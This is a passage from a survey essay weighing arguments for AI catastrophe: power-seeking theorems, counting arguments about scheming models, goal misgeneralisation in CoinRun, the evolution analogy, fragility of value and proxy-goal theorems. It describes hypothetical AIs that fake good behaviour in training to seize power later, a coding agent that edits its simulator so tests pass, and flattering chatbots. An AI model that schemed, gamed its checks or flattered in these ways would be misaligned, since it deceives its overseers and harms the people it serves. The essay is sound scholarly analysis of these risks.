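The theorem gives every shuffle of an agent's values the same weight, which is like assuming that training has no effect on which goals an AI gets. Thorstad is right that we can't infer from such a theorem how a trained AI will probably behave. He also claims, less convincingly, that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training to conclude that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity. Perhaps it would, but according to the orthogonality thesis it could reach that conclusion and not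 care. Thorstad can rely on his own values because he knows something about how he acquired them, but the two sides disagree about whether training gives an AI similarly dependable values.

### Power as a wider set of prospects

Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney describes each situation by the lotteries that an agent could bring about from there, and an agent with more power has a wider range to choose from.

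He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the money-pump arguments that all advanced AI would do so. He assumes less than Gallow about the agent's random goals. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of goals is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but he doesn't require the agent's scores for different outcomes to be independent.

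In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two situations, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some more. The agent is more likely than not to choose the one that offers more. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some small risk to get it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it made the agent better at everything it might want to do.

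Dreamland poses no problem for these results, because an agent that enters Dreamland gives up the lotteries available elsewhere. The results also cover some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. A surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it normally has others to choose from, so survival normally widens its choice. Free information can't narrow the choice, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

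But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what an agent with random goals will do. His proof uses two kinds of power over three possible outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. The table gives the expected utility of each kind of power for two different agents.

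| Agent | Power to rule one outcome out | Power to make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that would accept every outcome except one wants power that protects it from that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants power that makes that outcome more likely. Neither kind of power is greater in a way that helps us predict which one an unknown agent will choose. We could predict its choice only if we knew something about how it got its goals.

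Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even so, such an agent wouldn't always try to get it. Suppose an agent values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and a failed attempt at absolute power leaves it with 0. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than the value it expects from not trying. An agent that expects 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10%, while one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%.

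Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't get close to absolute power and trying is risky. Bostrom made a similar concession in 2012, writing that an agent has most reason to gather resources if it has no serious rivals. Step 5 therefore depends on the separate claim that one AI could overpower everyone else. Instrumental convergence is much more useful to people who expect a single AI to get far ahead than to those who expect years of competition between many systems.

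Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would go along with whatever any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and it would take more work to say exactly when seeking power means taking it from others.

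Tarsney leaves open whether an AI might dislike seeking power. If we knew nothing about its preferences, a built-in liking for power would be as probable as a built-in dislike, so the two possibilities would cancel out. But developers can influence those preferences by training an AI to dislike seeking power, and Tarsney doesn't try to judge how well that would work. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

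Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne grant that researchers are still investigating how strong these arguments are, but think that an AI's circumstances could make them stronger. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have much less to lose from a bid for power. In the example above, its expected score for not seeking power would be closer to 0.1 than to 0.95. This is plausible, and it suggests that people could reduce the danger by treating AI systems better.

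A critic pointed out to Cappelen and colleagues that countries have conflicting goals yet seldom wipe each other out. They answered that countries deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, and that people might be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. In this answer, as in Tarsney's result, the danger depends on how unequal the two sides are.

### How much is enough?

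An agent might want some power without wanting a great deal of it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin addresses this by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's argument assumes that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and that agents have a reason to do whatever promotes their goals. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but it is surprisingly hard to say more likely than what.

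Comparing an action with doing nothing can't always show whether it promotes a goal. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job unless he does something further, such as emailing to ask about his application. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, but the test can't show this because it would compare doing nothing with itself. After rejecting two other baselines, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with another particular action. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal compared with sending an email.

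He then shows how an alarming claim can depend on a hidden comparison. If Brett's only alternative is to cook and eat poison, he has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants. Leaving out the alternative makes Brett sound like someone to avoid, but his reason makes him dangerous only if he is likely to face that choice.

Sharadin makes the same argument against Bostrom. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between the two. A reason to gather extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum, and a vast fortune would stop you from being middle class.

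Sharadin also considers a different definition, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If Sia wants to count all the sand on a beach, a world where she has counted 99% of the grains fits her goal better than one where she has counted half. Buying computers doesn't promote her goal on this definition, because it doesn't count any sand. But a good planner would still buy the computers if they made a full count more likely. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders could answer this way, though their argument would then depend on comparing probabilities again.

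Defenders' favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Even for an open-ended goal, he adds, having enormous resources is different from pursuing them. He would gladly have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing enormous resources is harder than pursuing more modest ones, and it can fail in worse ways.

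Sharadin's comparison is useful because it requires defenders to say what else the AI could have done. His gum example is less convincing. No purchase is completely certain, and an agent that cared only about getting the gum might keep spending to remove the last doubt, like Bostrom's machine with its million paperclips. A limited goal restrains an agent only if the agent also stops caring once success is likely enough, or if the extra certainty isn't worth the effort.

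A mind may also have many desires, and a single open-ended one could give it a use for unlimited resources. If each desire independently had a 1% chance of being open-ended, an agent with a hundred desires would have at least one open-ended desire about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sharadin's examples don't address this because each involves only one easy goal. But one open-ended desire among a hundred doesn't have to control what an agent does. Thorstad could always find a use for more money, but he still wouldn't rob the bank, because he cares more about other things.

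## Would training produce goals unlike the intended ones?

Power-seeking theorems give every arrangement of an agent's values the same weight, but developers train an AI towards particular goals. If training works well, an AI may care more about people than about power. Defenders of the argument give two main reasons to expect training to work badly. The first is that many different goals would earn an AI high scores in training, and most of them differ from the one its developers intended. The second is that natural selection, which produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, left people wanting something other than what it selected for.

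### Many ways to paint a barn

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or it might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks. They think it would most likely end up with a mixture. All of these preferences lead to a red barn, but they could lead to very different results if the AI became much more intelligent.

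In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examined a more specific version of this counting argument. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that behaves well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Only a few goals would lead a non-schemer to score well, such as wanting gold coins or wanting the reward itself. But a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now keeps its developers satisfied until it can act on that goal. So more of the possible models that score well are schemers than non-schemers, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

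This version avoids the "random potshot" objection because it counts only the models that remain after selection for high scores.

### A curve through ten points

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn general patterns. A network that has learned a pattern has to give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so by that reasoning training should produce memorisers. Researchers call this failure overfitting, and before deep learning many expected it from any model with more adjustable numbers than data points.

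A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the worry with polynomials. Take ten points on the line *y* = *x*, at *x* = 1, 2, and so on up to 10, and fit a polynomial of degree 20 to them. The polynomial has 21 coefficients and the points impose only ten conditions, which leaves an eleven-dimensional family of perfect fits. Each of them has the form

*p*(*x*) = *x* + *q*(*x*)(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 10)

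where *q* is any polynomial of degree 10 or less. The long product is zero at every data point, so *q* makes no difference there. It makes an enormous difference elsewhere. If *q* is just the constant 0.001, the polynomial predicts about 3,640 at *x* = 11, where the line gives 11, and most other choices of *q* are worse.

Picking one of these fits at random would be useless, but a method that picks the fit with the least bending gets the line exactly, however many coefficients it has, because every other fit bends. The method's preference for less bending is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

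Gradient descent has an inductive bias too, and for many tasks it is a good one. Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions, and 19,999 possible answers to each. Researchers trained the network on only 992 of the questions. The number of possible ways to answer the rest is about 430 million digits long, and nearly all of those ways give nonsense answers. But the network learned to answer questions it had not seen. Counting possible solutions would also suggest that bigger networks do worse, since they can represent more bad solutions, but they usually do better.

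Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately rewarding networks for failing on new data. These "poisoned" networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but in one case they got less than 53% of new examples right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. It avoided the bad solutions even though their weights were similar to those of the good one.

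One explanation, which *IABIED Book Review* summarises, is that good solutions tend to lie in broad, flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the score, while bad ones tend to lie in narrow regions. With many dimensions, small differences in width become huge differences in volume. A region that is 10% wider in each of 1,000 dimensions has more than 10⁴¹ times the volume, and a large language model has billions of dimensions. Carlsmith mentions another sign of inductive bias. A network that already fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data sometimes improves on new data if training continues.

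### The player that ran past the coin

The line is the right answer only if the points came from a line. If the true curve turns sharply upwards after *x* = 10, a method biased towards straighter curves will miss the turn. Defenders of the argument reply that, similarly, inductive bias may favour the simplest goal that fits the training data, but that goal need not be the one the developers wanted.

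In 2022, Langosco and colleagues showed that training can produce an unintended goal, using CoinRun, a video game in which an AI player has to get through a level and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Going to the coin, the end of the level, a yellow thing or a round thing would all have earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the player still went to the end and rarely got the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. *IABIED Book Review* retells the experiment and calls its omission from the 2025 book regrettable.

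CoinRun is good evidence for part of step 4. The researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, the player did very well in training, and it still learned the wrong goal. If large networks do better because they find simple patterns more easily, a larger network probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

But the experiment also counts against a strong version of the counting argument. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct the player. A vast number of strange rules would have fitted the new data, such as looking for the coin only in levels the player had already seen, but the player learned to look for the coin. The wrong goal it had learned before that was not alien either, since anyone watching could have guessed it.

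To correct the player, someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered. This is easy in a video game, but nobody can list all the differences between an AI's training and the situations a superintelligence might meet. The player was also far too simple to have pretended to want the coin.

### What should anyone count?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that proper counting never implied overfitting. Drawing on an argument by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, he pointed out that a simple rule uses fewer of a network's bits and leaves the rest free to vary. Suppose a network can store 10,000 bits, and a simple rule needs 100 of them. The other 9,900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ settings carry out the rule. If memorising the data needs 1,000 bits, only 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ settings do that, including every possible way of answering new questions. Settings that carry out the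 simple rule are therefore 2⁹⁰⁰ times as common. So if we count settings of the weights rather than the rules they carry out, we should expect networks to generalise.

Byrnes thinks this better way of counting still favours bad goals. A network that wants to be helpful has to store that particular goal, while a network that schemes could leave its goal to chance, which takes fewer bits. Whatever goal it ended up with would fit the training data, because the network would give the right answers in order to get what it wanted later. He concedes that the argument is worth very little to someone who has other reasons to rule out scheming, and that scheming takes extra computation because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling.

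This fixes the mathematics, but it assumes an odd sort of training, in which a network has all the abilities of a schemer before it has a goal. Gradient descent develops abilities and goals together, and a model picks up habits of answering helpfully long before it can scheme. Those habits may be the wrong ones, but they influence the model's later goals, so those goals are not drawn at random.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal. They see a goal as a way of summarising what a system does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Darwin's theory by arguing that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both kinds catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no further fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that evolution and training only have to produce behaviour that works in the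 situations a creature is likely to meet. That is a good answer for frogs in an ordinary pond, but if someone added black beads to the water, it would matter whether the frogs snapped at them. CoinRun's player faced a similar change when the coin moved.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) raises a problem for any way of counting. The example is a chord drawn at random in a circle, and the question is how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

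| How to draw the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on how the chord is drawn. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are good for people depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A commenter replied that good goals would be a tiny share under almost any division. The post's author answered by considering all the possible DNA that would grow into something at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these creatures would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain, but a selection process can produce legs fairly easily. We don't know how easily one can produce an AI that doesn't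 kill us, and we can't find out by counting the alternatives.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument with creationists' claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Working proteins resemble one another. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution needed only small changes to get from one to the other. Developers likewise start their search from human writing and existing models. Like the "random potshot" objection, this does not address the book's account of how training goes wrong. But starting from human writing makes a near miss much more likely than a goal with no connection to ours.

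### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of his argument and relies mostly on the looser one. The "strict" version assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the models that score well, so most of the probability goes to schemers. He illustrates his doubts about this version with an example. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob had Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might be inclined to divide the probability between the two cuisines more evenly than the number of restaurants would suggest.

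He also shows that training may easily overcome even a very high ratio of scheming goals to other goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half the possibilities. A hundred steps would then be enough to find the non-scheming goal, and training a large model may take more than a million. But extra steps help only if the scores or the inductive bias favour the non-scheming goal.

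The "hazy" version is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal. In his response to Belrose and Pope, he describes it as an argument from uncertainty: we should be pretty worried because we don't know which goals gradient descent favours.

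Belrose and Pope answer that an equally hazy argument predicts overfitting, and its conclusion is false. That is true, but it wasn't silly for researchers to worry about overfitting before experiments settled the matter. No experiments have settled whether training will produce a schemer. The hazy argument for scheming is a reasonable case for running them, but it doesn't support confidence that training will produce a schemer, as Yudkowsky and Soares would need it to.

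Belrose and Pope are also more confident than their evidence allows. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, so they need positive evidence that training avoids it. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires.

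The point about shallow networks has become much weaker since 2024. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the 2025 book's website, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B can carry out at most about 500 steps in a row before producing a token. But newer models can take many more steps because they write out long chains of reasoning and read them back.

### Two aliens and a squirrel

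The evolution analogy doesn't depend on counting. In the fourth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that natural selection rewards only passing on genes, so people will care only about that, choosing food for its calories and nutrients and having sex only to have children. The other expects people to want various things that merely went along with having descendants, and turns out to be right. People invented contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

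Yudkowsky and Soares add on the book's website that if people mainly wanted to spread their genes, they would be fighting for appointments at sperm and egg banks. They also ran an online poll asking whether respondents would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, if the children's parents had agreed. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically like having about 21,700 children (1,000,000 ÷ 46). Nearly 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. At $10,000, only 30% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not typical.

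*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, suggests how this sort of mismatch arises. Squirrels hide nuts because they have an urge to, and they may not know that this will provide food later. They are not very good at it either, as a few studies found that 70% or more of what they hide goes unrecovered. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to have descendants would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that, so the urge evolved first.

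Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent reinforces whatever improves an AI's behaviour most easily. They suggest that chatbots have acquired something like an urge to flatter people. Even an AI that learned a more sophisticated goal could learn the wrong one, because the training data don't clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to press the thumbs-up button.

The squirrel explanation fits language models badly in one respect. A language model learns what helpfulness is from human writing before its developers train it to be helpful, whereas a squirrel's ancestors had no concept of winter that natural selection could use. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about genes, which contain no concept of genetic fitness, while Claude Opus 4.5 can define it well. A model that understands helpfulness may still not have helping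 as a goal, but training can connect the concept it already has to its behaviour.

### Is training like evolution?

Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network. The genome contains nothing that a person learns in life, so evolution has only coarse control over what people end up wanting. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a neural network. The network could easily develop quirks that nobody could predict from the first program's objective, but those quirks would be little evidence of what happens when a network is trained directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything it has learned is lost, leaving only a slight change in how common different traits are.

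Pope had argued a year earlier, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, that we should look instead at how people acquire values during their own lives. Learning changes the connections in the brain that produce behaviour, just as gradient descent changes a network's weights. Barnett and colleagues give the example of someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, who will very probably think so too.

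Byrnes also rejects the evolution analogy, although he defends the counting argument. As *IABIED Book Review* summarises his view, evolution was a slow search for a good learning algorithm, whereas human engineers will design the learning algorithms for AI. They have designed most of them so far. The algorithms are often simple enough for people to write, and an automated search would be extremely expensive because it would have to train a new model to test each candidate.

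*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares AI training to dog breeding. People who bred wolves into dogs chose which behaviour to encourage, as AI developers do. The table shows how the four processes differ.

| Process | What it changes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Leaving descendants |
| Selective breeding | Genomes | Whatever the breeder wants |
| Learning in a human lifetime | Connections in one brain | Whatever the brain's inborn reward system responds to |
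| Gradient descent | Every weight in a network | Whatever the developers' score measures |

AI training resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution, but humans also have an inborn reward system. A child who grows up among people who condemn charging interest on loans probably cares what they think of her, while an AI may not care what anyone thinks of it. Even so, the child might not adopt their view, since medieval merchants found ingenious ways to collect interest though their church condemned it. On the other hand, the human reward system can make lying and cruelty feel good, and developers don't have to reward either when they train an AI.

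Dogs are a moderately reassuring example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should do better than breeding, because it doesn't depend on lucky mutations. But the post questions whether superintelligent dogs would be good for us, since they might replace humans with owners who loved them more and had more time to play.

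### The defenders' replies

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how gradient descent differs from natural selection in the fourth chapter of the book. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they accept that gradient descent has far more detailed control, but argue that this makes human-like values *less* likely. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. A complete guide to when lying is advantageous would not fit in the genome, so natural selection sometimes produced people who cared about honesty, which was simpler. Such a guide would fit in a model's weights, so gradient descent could produce a system that acts honestly wherever the developers are checking but has no concern for honesty.

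This reply turns the critics' objection against them, but it weakens the analogy. If the two processes differ so much that gradient descent wouldn't reproduce human honesty, then the history of sucralose and contraception is also a poor guide to what it will produce. The reply also fits poorly with the explanation of CoinRun, in which the player went wrong because training favoured a rule that was too simple, whereas here the danger is that training doesn't favour simple solutions strongly enough. Both could happen in different cases, but defenders would need to say when to expect each, which they can't yet do.

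*IABIED Book Review* replies differently, arguing that some AI training has two levels, as evolution does. To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers first collect people's choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. The reward model corresponds to the reward system that a genome builds, and the chatbot's training to a person's learning during life.

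The parallel is real, and it helps explain flattery, since people's choices can teach the reward model to favour praise. But gradient descent adjusts every weight in both the reward model and the chatbot. If the developers don't like the chatbot's behaviour, they can also collect new choices and train a new reward model, whereas natural selection worked only as people died or had children.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, a character called Simplicia makes a blunter objection. She complains that her opponent refuses on principle to believe that people can train for something and get it, though they train networks for very specific tasks all the time. Assistants that learned to follow instructions from examples in English, for instance, also follow instructions in other languages. They could easily have failed to do so, and their success is evidence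 that training can produce a general disposition from narrow data. It is weaker evidence about a system that could recognise when it was in training.

People are an odd example of creatures with alien goals. They would disappoint a designer who wanted as many copies of their genes as possible, but a designer who wanted them to eat, pair up and look after their children would be fairly pleased. Defenders of the argument can answer that the mismatch grew as people became more capable. For most of human history, wanting sex led to having children and wanting sweet things led to eating fruit. Then people learned enough chemistry to have sex without having children and sweet things without fruit.

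## Would slightly wrong goals be disastrous?

Training might give an AI goals that differ slightly from the intended ones. People live with such errors all the time. A doctor who cares a little too much about golf can still be a good doctor. Yudkowsky thinks small errors would no longer be tolerable once something with slightly wrong values controlled the whole future.

### The fragility of value

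In an early essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He imagined minds that have nearly all human values but lack one.

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings, but not what they are about, feels forever that it is making discoveries and helping friends, and does neither.
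- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

He does not claim that every missing value would ruin the future, only that more than one of them would.

A natural objection is that any successful mind needs something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new can't learn. Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration takes much less novelty than people want. Someone who will eat out a thousand times in a town with 20 restaurants, and cares only about the food, should try each place a few times and then always go to the best one. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* argues that people want a small, steady amount of novelty for its own sake, even if evolution first gave them the desire as a way of exploring. This answer is good for a mind built from scratch,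 but weaker for one that learns from human writing, which often describes people getting bored.

Katja Grace has pointed out, as Carlsmith recounts in an essay, that these goals are "slightly" different in a very particular way, because each leaves out a whole value. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. People writing descriptions make that sort of mistake, but a system that has learned from many pictures of faces usually doesn't.

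Whether a difference counts as small also depends on how we measure it. Deleting "not" from "do not kill" changes only one word of the sentence but enormously changes the value it expresses. Yudkowsky once suggested that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. That is plausible for something like a computer program, which a random edit will often break. Trained networks tend to be sturdier, because gradient descent favours regions where small changes to the weights hardly matter.

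### When a measure stops tracking value

The mathematical idea behind fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Suppose an AI maximises some quantity *x*, but people value *x* − *x*²/100.

| What the AI maximises | What people get |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −9,000 |

Anyone who had only seen cases up to 10 would think *x* an excellent measure.

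Carlsmith explains that a powerful optimiser searches far beyond the possibilities in which the measure and the value went together, a problem researchers call "extremal Goodhart". If the measure no longer tracks the value at all there, the outcome the AI ranks highest is worth no more to us than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter contains no people. He borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, in which two train lines near San Francisco share their stops from Balboa Park to West Oakland, and then one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. Similarly, moral theories agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they disagree wildly about what the best possible universe would be like.

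A wrong measure can still rise and fall with what people value, though. If people valued √*x*, the AI's measure would still be wrong, but raising it would keep making things better. Carlsmith notes that defenders of the argument have to say much more about when and why the AI's measure would diverge from what people value.

### How much would people have to tell an AI?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. In its model, a designer prefers some outcomes to others but can give the AI only an approximation of those preferences, called a proxy. The designer fixes the proxy in advance and bases it on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them, which is what "consequentialist" means here. The AI knows how the world works and picks the plan that scores best on the proxy.

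Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will do all it can to reach that goal, and will probably leave the world in a state nobody wants. They set a safety threshold between these two results and call anything below it catastrophic, so "catastrophic" doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

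Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep the AI above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*))]

*T* is the threshold. *q* is the average value an AI would achieve with the best goal someone could pick in complete ignorance, plus half the standard deviation. The part in square brackets grows as *q* shrinks, because good outcomes are then harder to find by luck. *p* is the highest average chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. The formula divides by *p* because the AI may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the designer has to supply something like a long list of alternatives.

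With invented values of 0.5 for *T*, 0.001 for *q* and one in a billion for *p*, the proxy needs about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that it still passes the tests. This risks a huge blackout. The company could forbid that trick if it thought of it, but there are too many others to list. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

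The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how people feel about one outcome gives no information about any other. Gallow made the same assumption about Sia's desires, and it is just as doubtful here. Someone who learns that people don't want to drown can guess that they don't want to burn either. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the AI generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not between clusters. They argue that this would hardly help, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too.

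That depends on how outcomes are clustered. "Everyone is alive and people are still in charge" covers a vast number of outcomes, and an AI could nearly always reach one of them by doing nothing. If an AI could treat them all as one cluster, *p* would be close to 1, and with the same *T* and *q* the theorem would require only about four bits. The theorem therefore shows that a safe goal is extremely hard to specify if people have to do it almost case by case, but not that an AI which has learned general concepts from human writing needs that much help.

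Marklund and colleagues also leave out two common situations. Designers can keep correcting a goal after the AI has started work, and today's companies mostly deploy systems whose weights no longer change and which don't explicitly maximise anything. The paper leaves for later research whether such systems still behave as if they were maximising something.

Another of their theorems, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. It concerns an AI that pursues its proxy while something holds it close to harmless behaviour. If some harmless policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can give, some proxy and some degree of pressure will do better than the harmless baseline. In this theory, a wrong goal is disastrous only when the AI pursues it too hard. Developers already restrain chatbots in a similar way when they penalise them for straying too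 far from the original model.

### How wrong is too wrong?

Thorstad describes an AI that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. Such an AI would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He thinks the argument for catastrophe requires a much worse flaw, and describes two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI sees far too little wrong with taking power from humanity. In "rapid swamping", the AI may recognize what is wrong with taking power, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the harm.

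A small error in an AI's goals can swamp its other values if the mistaken goal is open-ended. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as −1,000,000 and each extra cup of green tea as +1. It would not take over the world for a few thousand cups, but it would for a trillion. If the total value it placed on tea levelled off at 100, no number of cups would be enough. So the size of the error matters less than whether the value keeps growing with resources, and a superintelligence could get more resources than anyone before it. Thorstad's tea drinker is safe only if the value it places on tea has a limit, or if it refuses to do certain things however much tea they would bring.

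Thorstad accepts that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, but doubts that the resulting errors would be large enough to cause disaster. Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused because the aim was to save lives without unnecessary harm. The refusal is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but much weaker evidence about what goals a system has.

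One reviewer of the 2025 book also expects training to leave small faults but not murderous ones, because developers can punish attempts to harm people more heavily than any other behavior. The reviewer doubts that training would produce the unlimited goals that make world conquest attractive, and estimates the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone wrong.

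| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No near-disaster leads people to shut AI down in time | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The 2.6% result depends mostly on the two alignment steps. Raising both to 80% would bring the total to about 18%. Defenders would say the two steps are likely to fail together, because nobody can check which goals an AI has, whatever method produced them. The reviewer's 40% relies on a disaster with the effect of Chernobyl, which turned many people against nuclear power, so it is a guess about politics more than about AI. Even so, the reviewer calls the situation dire and thinks you are more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than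 in a car accident.

### Would our descendants pass the test?

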